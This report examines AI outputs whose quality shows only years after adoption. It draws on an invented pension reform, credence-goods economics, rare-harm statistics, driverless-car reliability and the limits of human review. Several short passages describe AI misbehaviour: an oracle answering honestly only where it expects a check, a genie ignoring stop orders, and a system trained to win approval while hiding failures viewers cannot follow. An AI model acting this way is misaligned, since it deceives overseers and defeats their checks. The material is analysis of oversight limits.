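# AI outputs whose quality becomes visible only long after people adopt them

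## What it means for quality to show late

Someone with the right training can judge some AI outputs, such as a translated letter or a proof of a theorem, on the day they receive them. But the worst faults in economic policies, research plans, designs for institutions and software meant to run for decades may come to light only years after people adopt them. This difficulty is older than AI. Since the 1970s, economists have written about goods that buyers cannot judge, and scholars of technology have worried about its unforeseen effects for about as long.

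Suppose a government asks an AI system to draft a reform of the state pension. Actuaries correct two arithmetic errors, lawyers check the wording, economists run projections, a parliamentary committee holds hearings, and everyone approves the draft. Twenty years later, three faults are plain. First, an annex lets pension credits for years of paid work rise with wages, while credits for years spent raising children rise only with prices. Wages have outgrown prices by 1.5 percent a year, so a year of child-rearing from the start of the scheme now earns 26 percent less pension than a year of work from the same time. Second, employers have turned much of their staff into contractors, whom the reform exempts from contributions, leaving the pension fund short of money. Third, nearly all savers left their accounts in the same default fund, so a market crash set off a huge sale of shares that drove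 share prices down further.

The reviewers did what this report calls pre-use inspection, meaning any examination or test of an output that ends before people adopt it. They were competent and caught two errors, but how much did that protect anyone?

Some writers hold that AI limited to tasks is safer than AI that governs, because people can check a task's output before acting on it. If such checks miss most of the problems that later appear in policies and institutions, an AI that only drafts them could do much of the harm people fear from one that governs.

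The pension reform is invented, but congressional staff in the United States already use the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, as Stan reports in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (2026), drawing on interviews by the news outlet Politico. The bills go to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, where lawyers turn ideas into statutory text. The office prepared 30,494 bills in one two-year Congress, nearly three for every bill that members introduced. It has 78 attorneys, and 58 percent of them have served for less than ten years. One person who has advised the office said that its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would take to write them from scratch. This is a single anonymous remark, and it concerns faults that a lawyer can see in the text. But lawyers who struggle to keep up with wording have little time left to consider what a bill will do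 in 2046.

The quality of AI's economic advice may also show late. In *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026), Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said that if he held the job today, he would rely on AI tools over staff economists for much of the daily analysis. Jared Bernstein, who later held the post, objected that the work depends on reading the room, which AI does badly. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a worry that AI will make decisions harder to explain and defend in federal rulemaking, where agencies write the detailed regulations under a statute.

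### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. In 1973 Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* added credence goods, which a buyer cannot reliably judge even after using them.

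Car repair is the standard example. A driver whose car runs again knows that the fault is fixed, but cannot tell whether the garage replaced the whole engine when an adjustment would have been enough, because the car runs either way. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a survey estimate that more than half of car repairs in the United States are unnecessary. It also cites a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. The Swiss comparison only suggests that some of the operations were unnecessary, since doctors may differ from other people in health as well as in knowledge.

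A customer at a garage can ask to see the replaced part, and a warranty makes the garage pay if the car breaks down again. Every model of credence goods that Dulleck and Kerschbamer surveyed assumes some protection of this sort: either the customer can verify what the expert did, or the customer can verify the result and hold the expert liable for it. These protections work badly for a pension reform. Anyone can read the text and verify what the drafter did, but that doesn't settle whether it was the right thing to do, and the result arrives long after the ministers who could answer for it have left office. Perhaps more importantly, a mechanic usually knows whether the engine needed replacing, so the customer's problem is getting an honest answer. An AI system that drafts a pension law may know as little about its effects in twenty years as the people who read the draft, in which case they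 wouldn't be helped even if the system were perfectly honest.

*The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey in the *Journal of Business*, applies the ideas of search and experience to the attributes of a good instead of the whole good. Most AI outputs need to be classified this way because few belong wholly to one class.

A proof comes nearest to a pure search good. Everything that makes it correct is on the page, so a reader or a proof-checking program can check it line by line before anyone builds on it. Whether the theorem was worth proving is a separate attribute and takes longer to learn. A short program with a clear purpose is almost as easy to judge in advance. A programmer can read all of it and run it on the inputs that matter, and a few minutes of use will often settle any remaining doubt.

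Testers can find out what a long-lived program does today, but how hard it will be to change is an experience attribute. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for choices that save effort now and make later changes harder. The extra work comes when somebody has to extend the program, perhaps ten years later and without its original developers.

The quality of a research agenda is even harder to judge. A referee can assess whether the questions are clear and the methods fit them, but it takes years to learn whether the questions lead anywhere. Even then the evidence is ambiguous, because an agenda that produces nothing may have been a bad idea or a good idea pursued by an unlucky team, and nobody sees what the same money would have found elsewhere. A research agenda is therefore partly an experience good, whose quality becomes clear with use, and partly a credence good, whose quality can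 stay uncertain even after use.

An economic policy is mostly a credence good because citizens never see the economy they would have had without it. Economists have to estimate that economy, and they can disagree about the estimate for decades. A constitution is a more extreme case. Lawyers may spot a contradiction between two clauses on first reading, but much of a constitution's worth lies in how it holds up in a crisis that comes once in a century, under politicians who have had generations to find ways around it. Direct comparison is also impossible, since no country lives under two constitutions at once.

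This ordering mixes two separate problems. The first is feedback latency, the time between adopting an output and learning whether it was good. Wine has a latency of an evening and a long-lived program one of perhaps fifteen years, but both are experience goods, and waiting is enough to learn whether either is good. The second is not knowing what would have happened without the output. When this is true of a policy, waiting helps much less.

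### Four ways a harm escapes inspection

An inspector can miss a harm because it is rare, diffuse, delayed or dependent on scale, and different things would reveal it in each case.

A medicine that injures one patient in ten thousand will probably injure nobody in a trial of three thousand people. Even a carefully run trial would then miss the harm. Inspectors can look for rare harms by checking more cases, or by choosing cases where harm is more likely.

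A diffuse harm is too small to notice in any one case but large in total. If a pension fund overcharges ten million savers by two dollars a month each, hardly anyone has reason to complain, but together they lose 240 million dollars a year. An inspector could check thousands of accounts one at a time and find nothing alarming. To detect the overcharge, somebody has to add up the charges and compare the total with what the service ought to cost.

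Delay is the most familiar problem, and the reaction to Furman included one possible example. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist whom Irwin quotes, pointed out that Furman's staff went on to run economic policy at the Treasury and to found a budget research centre at Yale. A White House that replaced such people with AI might get equally good memos this year but have no experienced economists in twenty years, and no one who could check the AI's work. This is a forecast, and others dispute it. Casey Mulligan, who built AI tools at two federal offices, said they made economic research quicker and so raised the demand for economists.

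A scale-dependent harm appears only when many people or systems adopt the same output. USC Dornsife's *Erik van Der Vleuten talks about the unintended consequences of technology* gives the example of antibiotics, which save lives but whose overuse has bred resistant bacteria that threaten other patients. A trial with a thousand patients cannot measure what happens to the bacteria when a billion people take the drug, even if researchers run it longer or more carefully.

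An output's quality can show late for several reasons at once. The harm from the default fund in the pension reform depends on scale, because it requires millions of savers in the same fund. It also requires a market crash, which is rare. And it is delayed, because the accounts need years of contributions before their sale can move prices. A two-year pilot with ten thousand savers would therefore have gone smoothly.

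### Latent flaws and later-arising harms

All four describe how a harm gets past an inspector. They leave open whether a better inspector would have caught it, and the value of inspection depends largely on the answer.

A latent flaw is a defect already present in the output at inspection, which a good enough inspector could find. The rule on child-rearing credits is an example. It was in the annex from the first day, and anyone with a spreadsheet and an ordinary assumption about wage growth could have worked out the 26 percent. The reviewers missed it because the gap in the first year was only 1.5 percent and they had much else to read. A later-arising harm depends on events, responses or scale of use after adoption, so nobody can find it by inspecting the output alone. The exemption for contractors did no damage until thousands of employers changed their behavior, which they had not yet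 decided to do when the reviewers signed.

The credits rule caused harm just as slowly as the exemption did, so a long delay doesn't prove that inspection couldn't have found the problem. When a product fails after twenty years, someone has to ask whether the cause was there from the start.

Better inspection can remove latent flaws, whether through more reviewers, more time, better tools, or perhaps other AI systems set to search for errors. But harms that arise later have to be predicted before adoption or observed after it. An economist on the committee might well have warned that employers would exploit the exemption. That warning would have been a forecast of how people respond to a law, and the committee would have had no sure way to tell it from five other forecasts that turned out wrong.

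In practice, an inspector needs different knowledge in the two cases. An inspector can find the flaw in the credits rule by studying the draft together with facts already known. Foreseeing the contractors requires knowing what other people will do in circumstances that don't yet exist, which the inspector can't learn by rereading the draft. A perfect forecaster would have seen the contractors coming, and the harm would then count as a latent flaw, so in principle the line is only a matter of skill.

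Software has many borderline cases, such as programs that are correct today but fail when their surroundings change. Many older programs store the time as a count of seconds since the start of 1970, in a space that runs out in January 2038. Such a program can work without error for decades, but the flaw is latent because the failure date can be calculated from the code. Suppose instead that a program reads prices from another company's service, and it fails after eight years because the company changes its data format. Nothing in the code showed that the change would come, let alone when.

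A careful inspector could still have asked at the outset what the program does with data it cannot read. If it stops and raises an alarm, someone loses an afternoon to the change, but if it carries on with wrong prices, it may do damage for months. It is sensible to count this case as both a latent flaw, the missing safeguard, and a later event, the change of format, which no inspection could have revealed. Many real failures probably combine the two, so it is risky to assign them to one category from a short summary.

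### The Collingridge dilemma

When people inspect an output before using it, it is easiest to change, but they also know least about its effects. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

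*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that a technology becomes harder to control as people and institutions adjust their behaviour around it and groups form that have an interest in keeping it. By its twentieth year, the pension reform has many such defenders. Fund managers depend on its fees, employers have built their payrolls around contractors, and savers have planned their retirement around what it promised. Even fixing the credits rule, which would have taken a drafter one line before the vote, now means paying two decades of arrears to a large share of the country's parents. The dilemma therefore also applies to latent flaws that an inspector has missed.

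*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments either act on limited information or wait for conclusive data that may arrive too late to prevent harm. Testing in advance only partly resolves the dilemma, because the behaviour of AI systems in controlled evaluations does not always predict how they perform once people deploy them. The paper recommends putting less weight on predicting harms and more on limiting how far they spread and staying able to adapt.

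Collingridge had reached a similar view. He wanted decisions to be corrigible, or easy to correct when they turn out badly. Genus and Stirling list other strategies of his that later writers have tended to neglect, such as keeping several options open and choosing technologies that still work tolerably when someone makes a mistake. They add that the dilemma's first half is less absolute than it sounds, because people who don't yet know how a new technology works may know enough about similar past decisions to avoid the biggest mistakes. For the pension reform, a government could start in one region, keep the old scheme open beside the new one, and require parliament to review the figures after five years.

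Those precautions would have helped somewhat. After five years the gap in the credits would have been about 7 percent, large enough for an auditor to notice, and the first employers would have begun to move their staff. But the default fund would still have passed the regional trial, because one region's savings are too small to move the market. Corrigibility also has drawbacks. A pension that parliament may reopen every five years gives a 30-year-old less security, and a constitution that a bare majority can rewrite is easy to correct but gives a minority little protection.

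## What a test before use can and cannot detect

A statistician could have predicted much of what a regional trial of the pension reform would reveal. The prediction depends on how often a harm occurs, how much it stands out from what would happen anyway, how soon it appears, and whether the people in the trial affect one another. Even competent testers can go wrong on any of these, and a statistician can calculate by how much.

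### Rare harms

Suppose an AI system gives tax advice, and one user in 10,000 gets advice that leads to a ruinous fine. Before release, testers check 3,000 cases. Each case has a 0.9999 chance of being harmless, so the chance that the testers see nothing wrong is 0.9999^3000, or about 74 percent. If five million people then follow the advice, about 500 of them will be fined.

The testers don't know the true rate, of course. They know only that 3,000 cases went well, and they want the highest rate of harm that is still compatible with this. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean test only 5 percent of the time. With a harm rate p and n cases, a clean test has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the limit is the value of p for which

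(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 medical article. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), urged surgeons to remember the rule when they have not yet had a disaster with a procedure.

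For the tax adviser, the limit is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. The clean test is therefore consistent with ten times the actual rate of harm, or 5,000 fines among five million users. Bringing the limit down to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean cases. The rule can also be too pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when people combine several risks. If an output has ten parts, each with its own clean test of 3,000 cases, the ten limits add up to one in 100, although it is very unlikely that all ten parts are as bad as their limits allow.

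### Diffuse harms

Some harms are common enough to turn up in a test, but they also happen to people who never use the output. Suppose an AI budgeting assistant raises the share of people who fall behind on their bills each year from 5.0 to 5.1 percent. A year-long trial with 3,000 users and 3,000 non-users should find about 153 cases among users and 150 among non-users. Chance alone commonly moves either count by a dozen, so a gap of three can't show whether the assistant caused harm.

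With n people in each group, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of √(2p(1 − p)/n). Testers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, d, and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For that, d must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²,

which for the budgeting assistant is 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.001², or 760,000 people in each group. Hardly any developer would run such a trial. Yet if 100 million people adopt the assistant, 100,000 more of them will fall behind on their bills every year.

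Because the formula squares d, detecting a harm half as large takes four times as many people. If the assistant had raised the rate to 6 percent, about 7,600 people per group would have been enough. Besides recruiting enough people, the testers must think to count unpaid bills and must assign the assistant at random. If people choose for themselves, a slight difference between those who want a budgeting assistant and those who don't could easily create or hide a gap of a tenth of a percentage point.

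### Delayed harms

An AI-written program might have a hundred flaws that each take five years on average to appear. If the hazard is constant, meaning that a flaw that hasn't appeared yet is as likely to appear this week as in any other week, the share of flaws that appear within t years is 1 − e^(−t/5). Testers would therefore find about five of the hundred flaws (4.9 percent) in a three-month test. After five years, users would have met about 63.

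Testers can sometimes make up for a short test by running many copies of a program. Running 100 copies for three months gives 25 years of use in total. If a flaw appears on average once every five years in each copy, independently of the others, the testers should see it about five times. This works only if the hazard is constant, meaning the flaw is as likely to appear in a program's first three months as in any later three.

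If a program relies on a security certificate that expires after exactly two years, a three-month test won't reveal the problem, whether it runs one copy or a million. A programmer may still notice the expiry date by reading the code. Many slow harms in policy probably behave like the certificate, because something has to build up first: savings in an account, resentment, or a generation of officials who never learned to do the work themselves. Adding people to a trial does little to detect such harms unless some early sign predicts them.

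### Scale-dependent harms

All these calculations assume that what happens to one person does not depend on who else uses the output. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference between units", and harms that depend on how many people use the output violate it.

In a hypothetical town, commuters can reach the centre by a motorway that always takes 30 minutes or by a back road that takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. Five hundred local drivers use the back road each morning, so it takes them 20 minutes. An AI route adviser recommends the back road to motorway drivers. Testers try the advice on 3,000 drivers, one at a time on different mornings, and each saves about ten minutes. By the rule of three, the advice harms at most one driver in 1,000.

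After release, 2,500 drivers follow the advice on the same morning. With 3,000 cars on it, the back road takes 45 minutes. The drivers who took the advice lose 15 minutes compared with the motorway, and the locals' trip takes 25 minutes longer than before. A randomised trial with 100 users would also have missed this, since 100 extra cars add only one minute. The advice saves its users time only while fewer than 1,000 of them follow it at once.

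Testers can make the assumption hold by choosing a larger unit. For example, they could give the adviser to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, then compare the towns, as long as the towns don't share roads. For the default fund in the pension reform, the unit would have to be the whole country, so the government would have no comparison group.

### The limits for software and driverless cars

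Aircraft engineers ran into the problem of rare harms early. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

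In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long engineers would have to test a system to show that it has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, so engineers testing a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. The calculation also assumes a constant chance of failure per input. If the chance changes during the flight, the engineers have to test each moment of the flight separately, which takes even longer.

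Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli studied an experimental program in which removing six bugs had brought the chance of failure per input below one in 1,000. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to the faults that cause the most failures appearing first. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testers cannot wait that long, but 100,000 customers using the program would together encounter such a fault about 20 times a year.

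Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a program is to keep running without failure when its past record is the only evidence. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without failure. This gives little assurance about software meant to last decades, because after one year without failure, the chance of 20 more is one in 21, or about 5 percent.

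Kalra and Paddock applied similar statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. Crashes on American roads were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so their rates can be measured over fewer miles.

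| Miles needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the cars' rate is… | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| within 20 percent of the estimate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| lower than the human rate, if it is really 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

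The formula behind the bottom row has the same form as the one for diffuse harms, and detecting a small difference again takes a very large test. If the cars caused only 5 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have to drive 215 billion miles to show it.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is true, but 100,000 cars on public roads would already be in use, so their driving would hardly count as a test before use.

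The evidence arrived more or less this way. By the end of June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, as Sataua reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). It found 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than among comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's published figures for the first 220.6 million miles imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 50. A difference that large can be detected in far fewer miles than a 20 percent improvement. An independent study, which TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes, found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for humans, over about 50 million miles. The numbers for deaths alone are still small. At the rate Kalra and Paddock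 used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles.

There is now good evidence that these cars injure fewer people, and Waymo gathered it while running a taxi service. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, cautioned in an interview with Sataua that the software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles behind that evidence may have been driven by versions no longer in use. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets, but its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones on freeways. The company made corrections after incidents in May 2026, but in November three cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, and California barred Waymo from freeways. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers could not use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

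### What inspectors can add to a test

The rule of three relies only on the count of cases, but testers usually know more. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that they should use this knowledge, partly because deliberately cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. If an earlier version of the tax adviser worked in the same way and handled 27,000 cases without harm, the testers could add these to their 3,000 and lower the limit to one in 10,000.

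Littlewood and Strigini object to judging a program by the record of others developed in the same way, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Even if the projects are alike, ten successes in ten attempts give somebody who started from ignorance only 11/12 confidence that the next attempt will succeed. They also show that if an engineer wants even odds of a million hours without failure after testing a program for 1,000 hours without failure, the engineer must have thought the odds were nearly even before the test.

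Knowing how a harm comes about is more useful than counting past successes, and it can help with all four problems. A traffic engineer knows that roads fill up and could have predicted the jam on the back road without a trial. This knowledge helps less with diffuse harms. Someone who understands the budgeting assistant might guess that it encourages overspending, but could hardly guess by how much. This approach also doesn't work when nobody understands the mechanism yet, which is a serious limitation for new kinds of output.

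A mathematician or a proof-checking program can prove that software meets its specification for every possible input, not just a sample. This deals with rare failures, and with delayed ones whose cause is already in the code, such as the certificate that expires. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that such proofs are feasible only if engineers design the system for them from the start. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. It may also leave out what matters. For example, a proof that the route adviser always picks the fastest road in current traffic would not keep the 2,500 drivers out of the jam.

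Stress tests compress time or make conditions harsher. They work best on failures that take a long time to appear. For example, a tester who sets a computer's clock forward two years will discover in an afternoon that a security certificate expires within that period. Stress tests can also expose rare failures if the testers know which conditions make failure more likely. Engineers can overload a bridge to learn how it will hold up under normal traffic, but software tends to fail on odd combinations of events, and testers often have no load to increase.

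Butler and Finelli describe a favourable case in which a program receives one input a day in real use but can process it in a tenth of a second in a test. Testers could check such a program to the aircraft standard in about 16 months. A flight-control program receives ten inputs a second, so its testing can't be sped up this way. Computers have since become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that very long simulated tests are now feasible. But the results are only as reliable as the simulation and the method used to judge whether each answer was right. For tax advice, judging the answers may be the harder problem. Simulating many users at once could also reveal harms that appear only at scale, such as traffic jams, but only if the simulated drivers react to a jam as real ones do.

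The most direct way to address rare harms in AI systems is extrapolation. A language model may behave safely in a small trial yet give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the probability that the model responds to each test query with the unwanted behaviour. This yields more information than counting failures, because it can reveal that a query has a one in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer even if the model has never given that answer. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

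If the forecasts reach only about a thousand times beyond the size of the test, a developer who expects a billion requests would still need to test about a million. The method also examines each query separately, so it would detect a route adviser that occasionally sends a driver into a lake, but not the congestion caused by one that sends every driver down the same road. It requires querying a model many times, whereas a parliament that has adopted a pension law has only one case to observe.

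## Arguments about whether human review makes AI outputs safe

People who trust human review rarely rest their case on any single test. They point out that an AI system that only drafts a pension law can't bring it into force, so somebody always gets the chance to refuse it. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI system limited to tasks hands over an output and then waits.
2. People can tell whether the output is good before they act on it.
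3. When they can tell that an output is bad, they don't act on it.
4. An AI system that governs acts without waiting, so nobody can stop its bad decisions in advance.

If all four premises are true, limiting AI to tasks prevents bad outputs from doing harm, while letting it govern does not. Outputs whose quality becomes visible only long after adoption cast doubt most directly on the second premise, but the other three are also less certain than they seem.

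### What waiting for approval achieves

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom sorts highly capable AI systems into oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next one; and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and perhaps very long-range objectives. He sees little point in giving a confined genie its own machinery for building things when people could ask for a blueprint, inspect it and build from it themselves. They would lose some speed and convenience, but they could confine the AI more tightly.

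Bostrom has less confidence in the genie's pause between commands. He calls the advantage of being able to order a genie to stop or undo its work largely illusory, because the genie will ignore the new order if finishing the previous command has become its final goal.

The contrast with a sovereign is also weaker than the argument requires. A genie could show its user a forecast of a command's results and ask for confirmation, but Bostrom notes that a sovereign could do the same. An AI system that ran a pension scheme could publish each decision three months before it took effect and let parliament veto it. People would then be about as safe as under a system that only drafts decisions, as long as parliament could recognise a bad decision within three months.

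Bostrom's favourable cases for human review are questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as whether a mathematical statement has a proof. Even an untrustworthy oracle would be useful for these. If checking every answer takes too much work, people can check a random sample. By the rule of three, if 300 randomly drawn answers are all correct, the share of wrong ones is probably below 1 percent. Bostrom adds that sampling can't show whether unverifiable answers are right, because a deceptive oracle could answer honestly only where it expects a check. When quality becomes visible only long after adoption, sampling fails even if the oracle is honest, because nobody can yet check, for example, how a random sample of new pension reforms will turn out by 2046.

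A forecast from the AI may not help much either. *Superintelligence 15*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, points out that the future is too big to describe in full, so the AI has to summarise it. People will then notice a bad detail only if the AI mentions it, which requires the AI to predict that the detail might bother them. A drafting system that hadn't learned that parents cared about how their pension credits grow would have no reason to mention the annex.

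Some reasons for preferring task-limited AI don't depend on judging its output. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, lists several. Such a system needs only enough power for its task, it can ask its users when something is ambiguous, and the task eventually ends. These are good reasons to expect less trouble from the system, but they offer less assurance about its output. A system could draft a pension law in an afternoon with modest resources, and the law might remain in force for fifty years. In the discussion below the article, one participant says that forecasting the distant future is up to the humans, and that this works if they have successfully linked short-term goals to long-term outcomes.

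Human review can make an AI that drafts safer than one that governs, even if reviewers miss most faults. If an AI system's drafts contain ten serious faults and reviewers catch two, people who adopt the drafts suffer from eight. People under an AI government that made the same mistakes would suffer from all ten. Review helps in this case, but much less than its proponents claim.

### AI learns best what people can check

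In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that solving a problem and checking the solution can take very different amounts of effort. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. In Wei's most extreme example, anyone can propose in a few seconds that people eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether this diet is good for them.

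Wei's "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei considers a task verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, people can check many solutions at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them.

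The diet meets three of these conditions reasonably well. Doctors agree that fewer heart attacks are better, researchers can try many diets at once on different groups, and they can rank the diets by how many people stay healthy. The diet fails on speed. It also fails on how closely the check tracks quality, because so much besides diet affects health. The pension reform fails on all five. Voters disagree about what a good pension is, and the results take decades. A country can adopt only one reform at a time, and wages, wars and birth rates blur its effect, so nobody can make the comparison needed to rank reforms.

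People can verify most outputs only in some respects. Wei says that engineers need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. This is true of what a visitor sees, but a layperson can't tell whether the site stores passwords safely or whether programmers will still be able to change it in ten years.

People can also make checking easier by preparing for it. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and good test cases for a program. But someone has to know the right answers in advance. A programmer writing full tests for a program that must run for thirty years would have to list what will happen to it in that time.

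As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also says that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions. A benchmark that didn't would struggle to become popular, so the record shows that AI masters tasks people can check easily, but includes too few other tasks to show that AI fails at them. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes a similar claim and says that skill at unverifiable tasks has to come from imitation or from whatever a model happens to generalise from its other training. That may work better than the law suggests. If it doesn't, AI will be least reliable on the outputs that people are least able to check.

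Misleading feedback can be more harmful than a lack of good feedback, because it can make an AI system worse. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early account of how machine learning could give people more of what they can measure at the expense of what they can't. In the discussion under the post, Christiano imagined an AI trained to act so that people watching videos of the results would find them acceptable. It would probably avoid killing anyone, because viewers would notice. But if things went wrong in ways too complicated for viewers to follow, the videos would still look fine.

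Choosing AI outputs by their early results is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose one in ten AI-written pension drafts exempts contractors from contributions, and the exemption makes the first years' figures look better because employers like it and hire more. A ministry that picks a draft at random has a 10 percent chance of getting the exemption. If it instead generates 20 drafts and adopts the one with the best early figures, it gets the exemption whenever at least one of the 20 contains it, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

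The calculation assumes that a draft with the exemption always looks better than one without it. If the flaw had no effect on how a draft looked, choosing the best-looking draft would leave the chance of getting a flawed one at 10 percent. Selection for approval therefore does the most damage when the same choice brings an early benefit and a later harm, as when someone skips maintenance or borrows to pay a bill. Training a model on reviewers' ratings has a similar effect, since it makes whatever they liked more common. Researchers have begun to run experiments that measure how far early ratings differ from later ones.

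Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, doubted in the same discussion that such a situation would last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and to reverse damage such as feeds that manipulate users into clicking. Christiano also thought it most likely that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe. Shulman's argument depends on people repairing harm after adoption. That is plausible for a news feed, which a company can change quickly, but less plausible for a pension promise that people have already relied on to retire.

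### The price of a check

Even when people can judge an output, they may decide that it costs too much. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a formula for the cost of verifying a task:

cost = wage × feedback latency / experience.

For a reviewer who earns 100 dollars an hour and whose experience is set at 1, verification costs 100 dollars if an error shows within an hour, as when a program fails its tests. If the quality of an output shows only after five years, or 43,800 hours, verification costs 4.38 million dollars. A reviewer with ten times the experience and three times the wage would reduce these costs to 30 dollars and about 1.3 million dollars. The five-year check would still cost 43,800 times as much as the one-hour check, because the same wage and experience apply to both.

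Catalini and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. They also expect that when AI can do a task cheaply but verification costs more than anyone will pay, firms will have an incentive to use the output unchecked, while other people bear much of the risk. If they are right, human review can fail to stop bad outputs even when people could have judged them.

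The formula gets the direction right, but its amounts are hard to take literally, because nobody pays a reviewer to examine a pension law continuously for five years. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this. In their model, latency stands for the time during which the reviewer is answerable for an undetected error, and the active work may be small. But then an hourly wage is a strange way to price that liability. The formula gives the same cost for reviewing a school lunch menu and a national pension law if both take five years to show their quality and the same person reviews them. An insurer would charge far more to cover the pension law, because a mistake in it could cost billions.

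The formula also puts a price on observing an output's results, which reviewers can't do before people adopt it. A reviewer who withholds approval until the results are in will therefore never see them. Before adoption, reviewers can only read, calculate and forecast. Eight people working on the pension draft for three weeks at 100 dollars an hour would cost 96,000 dollars. Any government can afford that, but the reviewers still couldn't observe the labour market of 2046.

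Catalini and colleagues divide the cost of verification by the reviewer's experience because an expert can foresee how something will turn out without waiting for it. They concede that experts also charge more, so if a reviewer with twice the experience costs three times as much, verification becomes 50 percent more expensive. However, they don't make experience depend on how long an output's quality takes to become visible, as it must when that takes a long time.

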